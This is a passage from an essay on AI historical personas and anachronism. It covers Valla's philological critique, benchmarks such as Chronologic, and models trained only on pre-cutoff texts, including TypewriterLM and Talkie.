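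The choice of weights can also decide close cases. Suppose one answer gets 9, 5 and 4 on the three criteria, and another gets 4, 8 and 7. The first wins by 6.35 to 6.15 with Halpern's weights, but the second wins by 6.33 to 6.00 with equal weights. Publishing the three marks separately would let readers apply their own weights. The sixty answers also include only one attempt at each question under each condition, although Thomas says that the model's answers vary. Repeating each question ten times would take very little computing, but the historian would have 600 answers to mark.

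The hardest problem to remove is that the model still knows about Lincoln's later life. Sturgeon and colleagues specified an era and a knowledge cutoff for each of their historical personas when generating the training answers, yet training hardly changed what the model internally treated as true. The performance may still be convincing, since people can also pretend convincingly not to know something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as though they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as people who really didn't know the solution, and their peers couldn't detect the pretence. A model that can pretend this well might give the right answers for 1848, but a historian who reads only those answers might miss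 the places where the pretence fails.

The problem is most likely to show up on questions where the later Lincoln is famous for a different emphasis. In the speech of 12 January 1848, Lincoln said that any people with the will and the power have "the right to rise up, and shake off the existing government", and that part of a people may do so in the territory it inhabits. By 1861 he insisted that no state could lawfully leave the Union, although he still acknowledged a right of revolution. A tester could ask the 1848 persona whether part of a nation may break away and govern itself. If it defends perpetual union, it is speaking from the wrong year.

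## Anachronism in language and ideas

Anachronism means placing a fact, word, idea or moral outlook in a time where it does not belong. A persona can speak from the right year, with the right opinions, and still use words or ideas from another century. Each kind of anachronism needs its own check.

Suppose a model plays Isaac Newton in 1720. If the persona mentions Neptune, it makes an error of knowledge, because astronomers discovered the planet in 1846. If it calls itself a scientist, only the wording is wrong. William Whewell coined "scientist" in the 1830s, and replacing it with "natural philosopher" fixes the sentence. Rewording can't fix the persona's explanation that a falling apple turns potential energy into kinetic energy. "Potential" and "energy" were already English words, but physicists developed the concept in the nineteenth century. Newton also owned shares in the South Sea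 Company, which shipped enslaved Africans to Spanish America. A persona that apologises for this has its facts right, but may have taken its moral outlook from the present.

A grader can catch the mention of Neptune with a list of dated events and the word "scientist" with a historical dictionary. Catching the energy example requires some knowledge of the history of physics. The apology is the hardest to judge. A few Quakers had already condemned slavery by 1720, so the grader needs evidence of what Newton himself thought.

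### How Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine, who died in 337, supposedly gave Pope Sylvester control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked it in 1440, in a work Christopher Coleman translated as *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (Valla, 1922). Coleman credits Valla with the first effective use of changes in the meaning of words to test a document.

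In the decree, Constantine acts together with "all our satraps". Satraps were Persian governors, and Valla had never read of a Roman one. He also complained that the author used *seu* ("or") to mean "and", and wrote *militia* where a Roman would have written *milites* (soldiers).

Other words were good Latin, but the forger attached medieval ideas to them. The decree describes the emperor's diadem as a crown of gold and gems, whereas Valla said that a diadem was a band of cloth. It also makes the Roman clergy consuls, although Rome customarily had only two consuls at a time. A dictionary check alone would have missed both errors.

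Valla also found a clear factual error. Quoting the proverb that liars need good memories, he pointed out that the decree ranks Constantinople among the chief sees of the church, though later in the text Constantine is still planning to build the city.

Most of Valla's arguments have held up. Pearse (2001), in *The Donation of Constantine*, checked each of them and found the core sound, although one relies on another forged document. Wolfram Brandes, in an appendix to Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007), confirms that satraps do not belong at Constantine's court. But Valla was wrong to doubt that any Roman province had them, because the empire kept satraps in Armenia until 536. His argument from silence worked because the titles of Roman officials are unusually well documented.

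Valla had his own reason for bias, since he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting Pope Eugenius IV over Italian territory. Renna's *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine in Historical Context, 1439–40* lists many rival accounts of Valla's purpose and adds that Valla wanted the emperor to take a larger part in Italian affairs. None of this affects the argument about satraps, which a reader can check without trusting Valla.

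Scholars have had more trouble using the language to determine where the forger worked. Paul Scheffer-Boichorst matched its phrases to letters from the office of Pope Paul I (757–767), which pointed to Rome. Fried replies that the matches show only that the forger had read the letters, which were also available at the Frankish court, and places the forgery there in the early 830s. Like Fried's forger, a language model has been exposed to old letters, in its case a great many, so period phrases in a persona's answer are weak evidence that the ideas are also from the period.

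### What a person could have meant

The English historian Quentin Skinner proposed a test for ideas in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). A historian may not say that someone meant or did something if that person could never have come to accept this as a correct description. The person may still dislike the description, as when a politician who knows what a lie is denies having lied. But a medieval writer could not have meant to contribute to a debate that began two centuries after his death.

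Skinner applied the same reasoning to omissions, arguing that we can say someone failed to do something only if they could have intended to try. An apology from a persona of the philosopher John Locke for failing to demand votes for women therefore requires evidence that Locke could have considered making such a demand. Skinner also rejected the familiar claim that Thomas Hobbes influenced Locke, partly because Locke never explicitly discusses him. A Locke persona that tells students it wrote to refute Hobbes presents a disputed scholarly theory as Locke's own account of his intentions.

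*Can We Ascribe to Past Thinkers Concepts They Had No Linguistic Means to Express?* (Prudovsky, 1997) raises a difficult case for this rule. The historian Alexandre Koyré credited Galileo with the concept of inertial mass, a body's resistance to changes in its motion, although neither Galileo nor his contemporaries had words for it. But people can reason with a concept before anyone names it, and a historian limited to Galileo's vocabulary might be unable to explain what was new in his physics.

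Skinner could answer that Galileo would have accepted the description once someone explained it to him. But the rule doesn't settle how much explanation is allowed, and with enough teaching Galileo might have accepted many modern descriptions. The problem is smaller for a persona, because it speaks as Galileo, whereas Koyré was writing about him. The persona describes the behaviour of moving bodies in terms Galileo had, though a museum caption can use the term "inertial mass".

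### What anyone in an age could have thought

In *The Problem of Unbelief in the Sixteenth Century* (1942), the French historian Lucien Febvre attacked the view that the novelist François Rabelais was a militant atheist. He argued that total rejection of Christianity was unthinkable in Rabelais's time because no non-Christian philosophy supplied the terms for it. Febvre called anachronism "the worst of all sins" and wanted historians to reread texts "with eyes of 1530 or 1540" (quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti, *The Unforgivable Sin*, 2022).

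D. P. Walker, reviewing the English translation of Febvre's book in The New York Review of Books in 1983, found Febvre convincing about Rabelais but not about the sixteenth century as a whole. Ancient atomist philosophy was already available in Lucretius's poem. The arguments of Celsus, a pagan critic of Christianity, survived because the Christian writer Origen quoted them to refute them. Febvre himself argued, in another 1942 book, that an anonymous author had used Celsus to attack Christianity in 1537. Walker concluded that we never know enough about a period to say safely that nobody in it could have had a particular thought.

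Later scholars have often asked the narrower question of what people could not say, rather than what they could not think. The *General Introduction* to a study of acceptable opinion in the sixteenth century describes this shift. A lack of openly atheist books may show that atheism was dangerous to print, but it is much weaker evidence about private doubt.

A grader should therefore fail a Rabelais persona that professes atheism because the evidence suggests that Rabelais was not an atheist, without claiming that atheism was impossible in 1532. A grader can call it impossible for a historical figure to name a planet that had not yet been discovered, but for most ideas and attitudes can judge only how likely they were for a particular kind of person at a particular date.

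### Prompting against further training

Researchers can measure some anachronism by comparing a model's prose with real prose from the period it imitates. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested two ways of getting period prose from a modern model: putting examples in the prompt and training the model further. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, stated the date, and told it to continue in the same style.

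GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, served as a comparison. Training it took 90 hours on eight high-end chips and cost an estimated $1,440. Its continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's but sounded much more like the period.

People are poor at dating short passages, so the team trained another model to guess publication dates, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They compared the dates it guessed for real passages with those it guessed for each model's continuations. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

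JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*),

where *P* and *Q* are the two distributions of dates and *M* is their average. It is zero when the distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it would be about 0.31 if the judge dated every real passage before 1950 but half of the model's passages after it.

GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example in the prompt and 0.350 with 20, so more examples didn't help. The judge most often dated GPT-4o's prose to the twenty-first century. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller modern model, scored 0.002 after further training on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations. The lower score doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is better than GPT-1914, because the judge was trained only to guess dates and could miss a modern idea in period prose.

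To look for anachronistic ideas, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War. One passage treated Alsace as part of Germany, and another dealt with beri-beri, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus but now know is a vitamin deficiency. A 1913 description of sunrise on the moon was full of colour, since nobody had yet seen photographs of an airless world. Descriptions of places outside Europe tended to make racial generalisations. The team wrote a question for each passage, trained GPT-4o-mini on the questions and answers, and tested it only on questions it hadn't trained on.

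Three experts then rated answers as plausible or anachronistic for a writer in 1914. They agreed 79.4% of the time, but "plausible" was twice as common as the other verdict, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result was 0.554, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. The raters often had to look up facts and also had to decide, as the researchers put it, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" The raters hadn't rated any genuine passages, so nobody knew how many they would have called anachronistic.

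The researchers therefore changed the task. New experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, three from models and one from the original book, and picked the one they thought was real.

| Source | Rated plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained further | 80.0% | 30% |
| Prose from 1905–1914 | not rated | 56% |

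Someone choosing at random would pick each source 25% of the time. If the experts had been unable to tell the further-trained model's prose from real prose, they would have picked each about 43% of the time. They picked the real passage 56% of the time, so they could tell the two apart, though far from reliably. The further training used about 200 passages and cost $29.50.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require training a model from scratch on period text. Their evidence was limited because they had tried only simple prompts on models from 2024.

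### Chronologic's questions

A larger team returned to the problem in September 2026 with *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. They took most answers word for word from the texts, because nobody alive can reliably write like a person of that time. They chose the texts by sampling a library collection at random, dropping famous authors, and then adding books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo.

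To check whether models had memorised the texts, the team removed obscure names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

Of the 866 questions, 359 involve filling a gap in a passage, such as a missing clause or opening sentence. Another 273 involve writing something new, including lines for a character in a novel. The other 234 test knowledge, reasoning and abstention. One of these is about the advantages of ferrite rod antennas from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio textbook. The correct answer is "insufficient information", because the antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

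Each question comes with a stated context. In one, the model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist who published a history of education in India in 1922, and say how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education there. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way, and that the Hindu College was founded long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, that Macaulay's influence was decisive, comes from an official report of 1882. It is authentic to the period but doesn't fit Basu.

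To test whether models used these contexts, the researchers shuffled them so that GPT-5.4 received each question with another question's context. Its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 on writing and by six or seven points on gaps and knowledge. The right context helped, but the model kept most of its score without it, probably because many questions contain clues of their own.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

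The researchers scored models in two ways. For likelihood scoring, they showed a model the real answer and several wrong ones, and calculated the average probability it gave to the tokens in each answer. The answer with the highest average counted as the model's choice. This method works only for models whose token probabilities researchers can read.

Talkie-1930, a model trained only on period text, did best. Its basic version chose the right answer on 39.5% of gap questions, compared with 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. Modern models can do worse than guessing on these questions because they assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to the right one in old prose. Further training on period books raised a small Qwen model's score from 8.6% to 36.2%.

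For the other method, models wrote their own answers. On 520 questions, a model judge compared each answer with the real one and passed it if it was at least as good. The judge wrongly accepted or rejected known answers less than 5% of the time. The remaining 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, had too many partly acceptable answers for a simple pass or fail, so the team used Bradley–Terry scoring. This method, which resembles chess ratings, gives each answer a strength *θ*. The probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* is

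*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)).

The judge compares every pair of reference answers in both orders, and a program finds the strengths that best fit the wins and losses. Two equally strong answers each win half the time. An answer that is stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that is stronger by 2 wins about 88%. The judge then compares the new answer with each reference to place it on the same scale.

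In one case, the model had to write as J. G. Barnard, a US Army engineer discussing coastal defences in 1861. The question was whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore ones.

| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| Barnard, one passage | 4.33 |
| Barnard, another passage | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 |
| GPT-4o, the answer under test | −1.65 |
| British text of 1873 | −2.33 |
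| Text on siege warfare, 1864 | −3.12 |

By the formula, GPT-4o's answer should beat the British text about 66% of the time but beat Barnard's weaker passage only about 5% of the time. The two genuine texts by other people came last because, despite their period prose, they did not fit Barnard's situation. One used British terms and treated guns that were still unproven in 1861 as established, and the other dealt with the wrong military problem.

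The team converted the strengths to a scale on which real answers average 90 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 15.9. It wrote that both types of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which suggests hindsight. The judge gave no reasons, but its instructions for this question warned against excessive confidence that rifled guns would win.

### Two judges of style

Style can also change what a sentence means. An 1888 medical textbook called the stroke of the heart's ventricles "the real cause" of blood flow. A modern language model called the heart's contraction and relaxation "the primary driver". All these words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. It also leaves room for other causes, while "the real cause" implies only one. A human grader could easily miss this difference.

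Underwood and colleagues therefore trained two small models to judge style. The first estimates when a passage was written. Its typical error on a single real answer is about 17 years, so the researchers use its estimates only to rank each answer among genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. If a model wrote exactly like the period, its ranks would be spread evenly. The date fidelity score is 100 when the ranks are spread as evenly as those of real prose, and near 0 when nearly all the answers look too modern.

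The second judge estimates whether a human or a language model wrote the text. The researchers advise giving this judge's authenticity score little weight because further training easily raises it.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Average date error (years) | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | +12.6 | 32.1 |
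| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | +79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | +27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, trained further | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | +2.9 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | +6.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | +6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | +4.0 | 23.7 |

The table has no Claude models because Claude was the judge of content. A positive date error means that the prose sounded too modern.

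The 2025 finding that prompting fails no longer holds for style. GPT-4o again wrote prose that sounded decades too late, but GPT-6 Astra, with only a prompt, missed the target date by an average of four years. Early and late errors partly cancel in this average, so individual answers could be further off. Further training made GPT-4.1 nearly perfect on both style measures and raised its writing score by almost ten points. But it also lowered the model's score on filling gaps by 27 points, so a convincing period style can come with worse reasoning about the passage.

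Writing is still the weakest area, with a best score of 71.7. Six human readers who compared 90 pairs of model answers agreed with the scoring system 68.9% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. A ten-point lead on writing meant a reader would prefer the leading model's answer about 55% of the time. If the same relation held for real answers, readers would prefer them to GPT-5.6's only about 59% of the time, although the researchers didn't test this.

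The two methods also suit different uses. A chatbot needs only one suitable answer, but a historian studying manners might want to measure how the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the stated date or country. This requires more accurate probabilities than any model in the study produced.

### Caricature

GPT-6 Astra's prose has the right average date but reads as pastiche. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate the differences between old writing and ours. In the models' versions of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real ones would not, and women are excessively pious. The researchers compare the dialogue to "Wardour Street" English, fake-archaic prose named after a London street once known for imitation antiques.

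Caricature is the opposite of modernising. Suppose characters in novels of the 1860s used "thou" in 2% of their speeches. A model that never uses it has modernised the dialogue, while one that uses it in 10% has caricatured it. Telling the first model to sound more Victorian could help, but would probably make the second one worse.

A date score can miss caricature. It averages the dates that the judge considers possible, so an answer with one phrase that is too old and another that is too new can still be dated to the right year. Visitors may also miss the caricature, or even prefer it, if they expect a Victorian to sound like one in a costume drama.

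Other signs of pastiche don't involve old words. In one example, a model imitating an American ladies' magazine of 1871 described a sleeve as close at the shoulder, wider at the elbow and edged with lace, for "a light and graceful effect". A real description named blue pique, white nainsook and Valenciennes lace, because its readers needed to know what to ask for in a shop. Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the imitation and noted that it combined sleeve shapes from two different decades. In another example, an answer written for a theosophical magazine of 1903 began "According to Theosophical doctrine". The doctrine was right, but a believer writing for other believers would be unlikely to introduce it that way. A Lincoln persona that begins "As a Whig of the 1840s" has the same fault.

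Models can often recognise such weaknesses in their own work. The researchers took answers that had scored below half marks and showed each to the model that wrote it, alongside the real answer. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a persona could improve by criticising and rewriting a draft before replying. But the models had a real answer for comparison, which a museum doesn't have when a visitor asks something new, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could fix the faults they recognised.

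### From kinds of writers to one person

Both studies are about kinds of writers, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". *Chronologic* names some authors, including Basu, but they are obscure enough that a model has to rely mostly on the description. A model playing Lincoln can also draw on his letters and reputation.

A test of period style is better at showing that an answer is wrong for a particular person than at showing that it is right. If hardly anyone wrote a phrase before 1960, it is almost certainly wrong for Lincoln. But an answer that would suit an Illinois Whig lawyer in February 1848 could still be wrong for him, because it might match Herndon's view of the war power instead of Lincoln's, and either view would pass the test.

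The date judge is also too coarse to distinguish the Lincoln of 1848 from the Lincoln of 1858 by a single answer. It has no standard for Socrates or Cleopatra, who spoke Greek. If their personas speak English, a "thou" comes from the translator and is no more ancient than "you". Graders can still check these personas for later concepts and moral attitudes.

Bradley–Terry scoring would transfer well to historical personas. Researchers could use passages from Lincoln's letters and speeches of 1848 as the real answers and rank a Lincoln persona's reply against them. The wrong answers could come from President Polk, from other Whigs who opposed the Mexican War, and from Lincoln himself in 1864. A reply in perfect period prose would then still score badly if it expressed another man's views, or views Lincoln held in a different year.

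## Models trained only on texts from before a given date

A modern model can write prose that fits the 1840s, but it has also learned about Lincoln's whole life and his reputation since. A period-only model is trained on nothing later than a chosen date, so it "has no posterior knowledge to suppress", as Kocur (2026) writes in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a study of such models for Polish.

Style used to be a strong reason for building these models, since Underwood and colleagues found in 2025 that prompting a modern model with examples did not produce period style. The best models of 2026 have largely overcome this problem, so avoiding hindsight is now the better reason. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a modern model, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed.

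The argument for these models is that a model cannot import later knowledge if it never read later texts. This holds only if every training text dates from before the cutoff, teaching the model to converse adds nothing modern, and the model cannot work out later ideas for itself. The last condition is not quite met. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) showed a few programs in Python, a computer language from 1991, to models trained on English texts from before 1931. The models wrote some correct new programs, though only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. This isn't an anachronism, since people in 1930 could also reason about something they had just been shown. But it means a correct statement about a later event may be a lucky guess rather than a sign of later text in the training data.

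### Dating the texts

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, 97.7% of them from books in Harvard's library. They derived the tokens from the same texts so that modern words wouldn't influence how the model divides up language. TypewriterLM appeared in June 2026 and has 7.24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

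Scans of old books contain modern material, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, which the team removed with automatic rules. Later editors also add introductions and footnotes. Historians call such additions to an old text interpolations, and look for them as part of external criticism. Transcription can also add modern material. Levine and colleagues found that recent AI systems read scans more accurately than older software but sometimes insert modern facts. The older software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the output raised this to 70%.

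Catalogue dates can also let later texts into the training data. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the likely sources to later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States* and the journal of the House of Representatives. The catalogue dated each series by its first year, 1882 and 1789 respectively, so later volumes could pass the date filter.

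Kocur audited 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals, before training on them. Searching for modern words and dates produced many false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and a scanning error turned 1289 into 1989. Kocur therefore excluded documents with weak signs of modernity only when several signs appeared together. The filter still missed eleven volumes of a late-1930s translation of Proust, because the library's classification described the original work rather than the translation. Text that was certainly too late made up 0.04% of the corpus, and all the doubtful cases from that library made up 0.38%.

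The largest of the Polish models has only 349 million parameters, but the effect of the training cutoff is clear. Kocur measured the improbability of a word under each model in bits per byte, which is the sum of −log₂ *p* over the word's tokens divided by its length in bytes. Words from after 1918 scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher than period words, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show. For a ten-byte word, this gap makes the later word about two billion (2³¹) times less probable.

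### Teaching conversation

After its initial training, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers usually fix this with example conversations written by people today or by modern models, which would introduce modern ideas.

Luo and colleagues built their example answers from old passages. An answer could use only words and numbers from its source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A program discarded answers that broke this rule. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote questions to fit 1,000 of the answers, and people checked them. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write such questions, which produced 287,860 usable question-and-answer pairs. The rule keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern preferences can still enter through the choice of examples, because a modern model ranked the first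 set and filtered the second.

Talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, was trained with more help from modern models. Levine and colleagues first trained it on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then trained it to give replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a modern chatbot. Levine and colleagues concede that the feedback from Claude makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

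### What TypewriterLM knows

To test the cutoff, Luo and colleagues built History-Event, a set of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's basic version averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. Some of that rise may come from modern vocabulary in the descriptions rather than from ignorance of the events.

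The researchers also described events to the models and asked what each one was and when it happened. They used the 1,744 events whose descriptions didn't reveal the year and whose questions Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer. Gemini also marked the answers. A strict pass required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the detail.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
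|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The version of TypewriterLM with more examples recalled something about roughly 7 of the 1,168 events after its cutoff date. This low count doesn't rule out more leakage, because the model recalled only 20.3% of earlier events, and its training data could have covered many later events that it also failed to recall. At the same recall rate, it would have recalled about 237 of the later events, so a fairer measure is 7 out of 237, or about 3%.

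The test can still miss leaks. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, yet it got no strict passes on the 1,025 events after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in, a kind of leak that questions about events can't detect.

For role-play, the low scores on earlier events are a bigger problem than the leaks. A museum could hardly use a persona that usually can't say what happened in its own century. TypewriterLM also answered only 43.3% of easy school science questions correctly, against 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Unfamiliar language explains part of such gaps. When the team rewrote everyday scenarios from another test in the prose of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A visitor's modern phrasing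 would probably make a model trained only on period texts perform worse.

Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is named after Leopold von Ranke, the German historian who wanted to show the past "as it actually was". According to daily.dev, it is a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Researchers could ask the 1929 and 1933 models the same question about German politics to see how four more years of text changed the answer. Göttlich and colleagues write that these models reproduce period beliefs more reliably, but give no measurements.

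### Whose past the texts record

Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed using such models in psychology. They hope that a society's texts preserve its shared mentality well enough for researchers to ask a model of it new questions. But most people in the past published nothing. Varnum suggested to Scientific American that researchers could weight a model's answers to correct for this and compare the results with other historical evidence.

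Suppose a model's answers favor a custom 70% of the time when it plays a man and 40% when it plays a woman. If men wrote 90% of the texts, the unweighted result would be 67%. Counting men and women equally gives 55%. Equal weighting corrects the bias only if women who published held the same views as women who didn't, and no weighting can recover the views of a group that left no texts.

Thierry Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that these models represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations. It separates claims about texts, discourse and populations. For example, a model might show that newspapers of 1913 often called a strike a "disturbance", and perhaps that this was a normal way to discuss strikes in print. Other evidence would be needed to determine whether most readers disapproved of strikes, which is a question about the population.

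The historian Benjamin Breen tested Talkie before its release and described the results in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (April 2026). When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. One reply gave the current US president as James Buchanan and his expected successor as Lincoln, which would date it to the winter of 1860–61. A cutoff sets the latest date of a model's training texts, but doesn't make the model answer as if it were that date. Breen thinks the etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, made Talkie's replies more like polite Victorian conversation. When he asked another 70 copies about themselves, the speakers they described were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often from London, with jobs such as physician and journalist.

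### Talking to a model of 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied how talking to Talkie changes people's views of the past. People tend to believe that morality has declined, although surveys over several decades suggest little change. The team randomly assigned 240 adults in Britain and the United States to talk with either Talkie, which it called "1930-AI", or GPT-5.5.

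Participants chatted with their model and then predicted its moral judgements. One item asked them to complete a sentence about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household, by guessing whether the model would label this good, bad or neither, and why. They had up to three attempts at each of four such items, with feedback, and then chatted again. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good.

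Participants assigned to Talkie rated people today 0.80 points below people 100 years ago before the conversation and 0.07 points above them afterwards. Their rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while their rating of people today barely changed. Participants assigned to GPT-5.5 rated people today 0.61 points below people 100 years ago before the conversation and 0.54 points below them afterwards. The change was 0.79 points larger in the Talkie group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Dividing this by the typical spread of individual changes, about 1.41 points, gives an effect size of *d* = 0.56, usually considered medium.

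The effect was smaller for ratings of how well people lived up to their values (*d* = 0.39). Talkie's users also reported more new insight (*d* = 0.41) but were hardly more likely to say they had reconsidered their own values.

The experiment shows that the conversation changed people's beliefs, but not that Talkie gave them a truer picture of 1930. GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie in size, style and ability, and participants knew which kind of model they had. Levine and colleagues have trained a modern model with the same design as Talkie and the same amount of computing, which would make a better comparison. Talkie's users often asked about women's rights, race and homosexuality, the topics on which old attitudes shock modern readers most, and this may have lowered their opinion of the past. If Talkie answered these users as it answered Breen, they may also have judged people of the 1920s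 partly by Victorian opinions. The team measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows whether it lasts.

Yakura and colleagues warn that a model trained only on texts from before a given date "should not be treated as a person sampled from a historical population". They describe it as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and call the idea of meeting the past a metaphor. They are less careful in their abstract, which opens with a question about the effects of "interacting with someone from 1930".

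### A period is not a person

A SourceForge mirror of Ranke-4B's project page calls the models "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their time. A historian can ask where a single witness stood and what he wanted, but nobody can tell how many independent sources an answer from one of these models draws on, even when the model is asked to play Lincoln.

A model with a 1913 cutoff would also produce a composite Lincoln. By then he had been dead for 48 years, and Americans had written many memoirs, sermons and centenary speeches about him. A popular story of 1906, *The Perfect Tribute*, had him write the Gettysburg Address on a scrap of paper on the train, although the earliest surviving draft begins on White House stationery. The model could repeat this legend in period prose. Its training texts would also cover the Civil War and the assassination, so a developer who wanted the Lincoln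 of February 1848 would still have to tell it to ignore those events.

Moving the cutoff to 1848 would remove the legends, but also most of the evidence. Few people outside Illinois had written about Lincoln, then a new congressman, and his letter to Herndon about the war power appeared in print only after his death. A developer could include private papers based on when Lincoln wrote them, but everything that survives from before March 1848 fills less than one volume of the modern edition of his works. For most questions, the model would have to rely on what other writers of the time said.

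Alexander Hamilton's case is similar. A model with a 1913 cutoff can't have learned from the 2015 musical, but it could have learned from Gertrude Atherton's romantic novel about him, *The Conqueror* (1902). Such a model is useful for testing Thomas's Miranda hypothesis. If its Hamilton also claims to have opposed slavery throughout his public life, the musical isn't needed to explain that answer.

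Breen volunteered to test Talkie and is enthusiastic about period-only models, but calls "Chat with Abraham Lincoln" a ruse even when it uses one, because published words give no access to a person's private experience. Breen suggests further training such a model on the works of Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, and asking which authorities it cites on volcanoes or magnetism. Readers could check the answers against Kircher's books. The aim would be to explore his "mental furniture", the assumptions and vocabulary he thought with, without pretending to speak to him.

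Yakura and colleagues propose a similar test as future work, in which a period-only model is trained further on one person's writings up to a given date and then tested on later writings it has never seen. A modern model would usually have seen those later writings. For Lincoln, developers could train on his papers up to January 1848 and test whether the model predicts the argument of his February letter to Herndon. They would first have to remove every biography that quotes the letter from the training data. Success might show only that the model had learned how Whigs argued about the war, so the testers should also check whether it predicts Lincoln's letter better than it predicts letters by other Whig congressmen.

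## Thin evidence: inference, conjecture and fabrication

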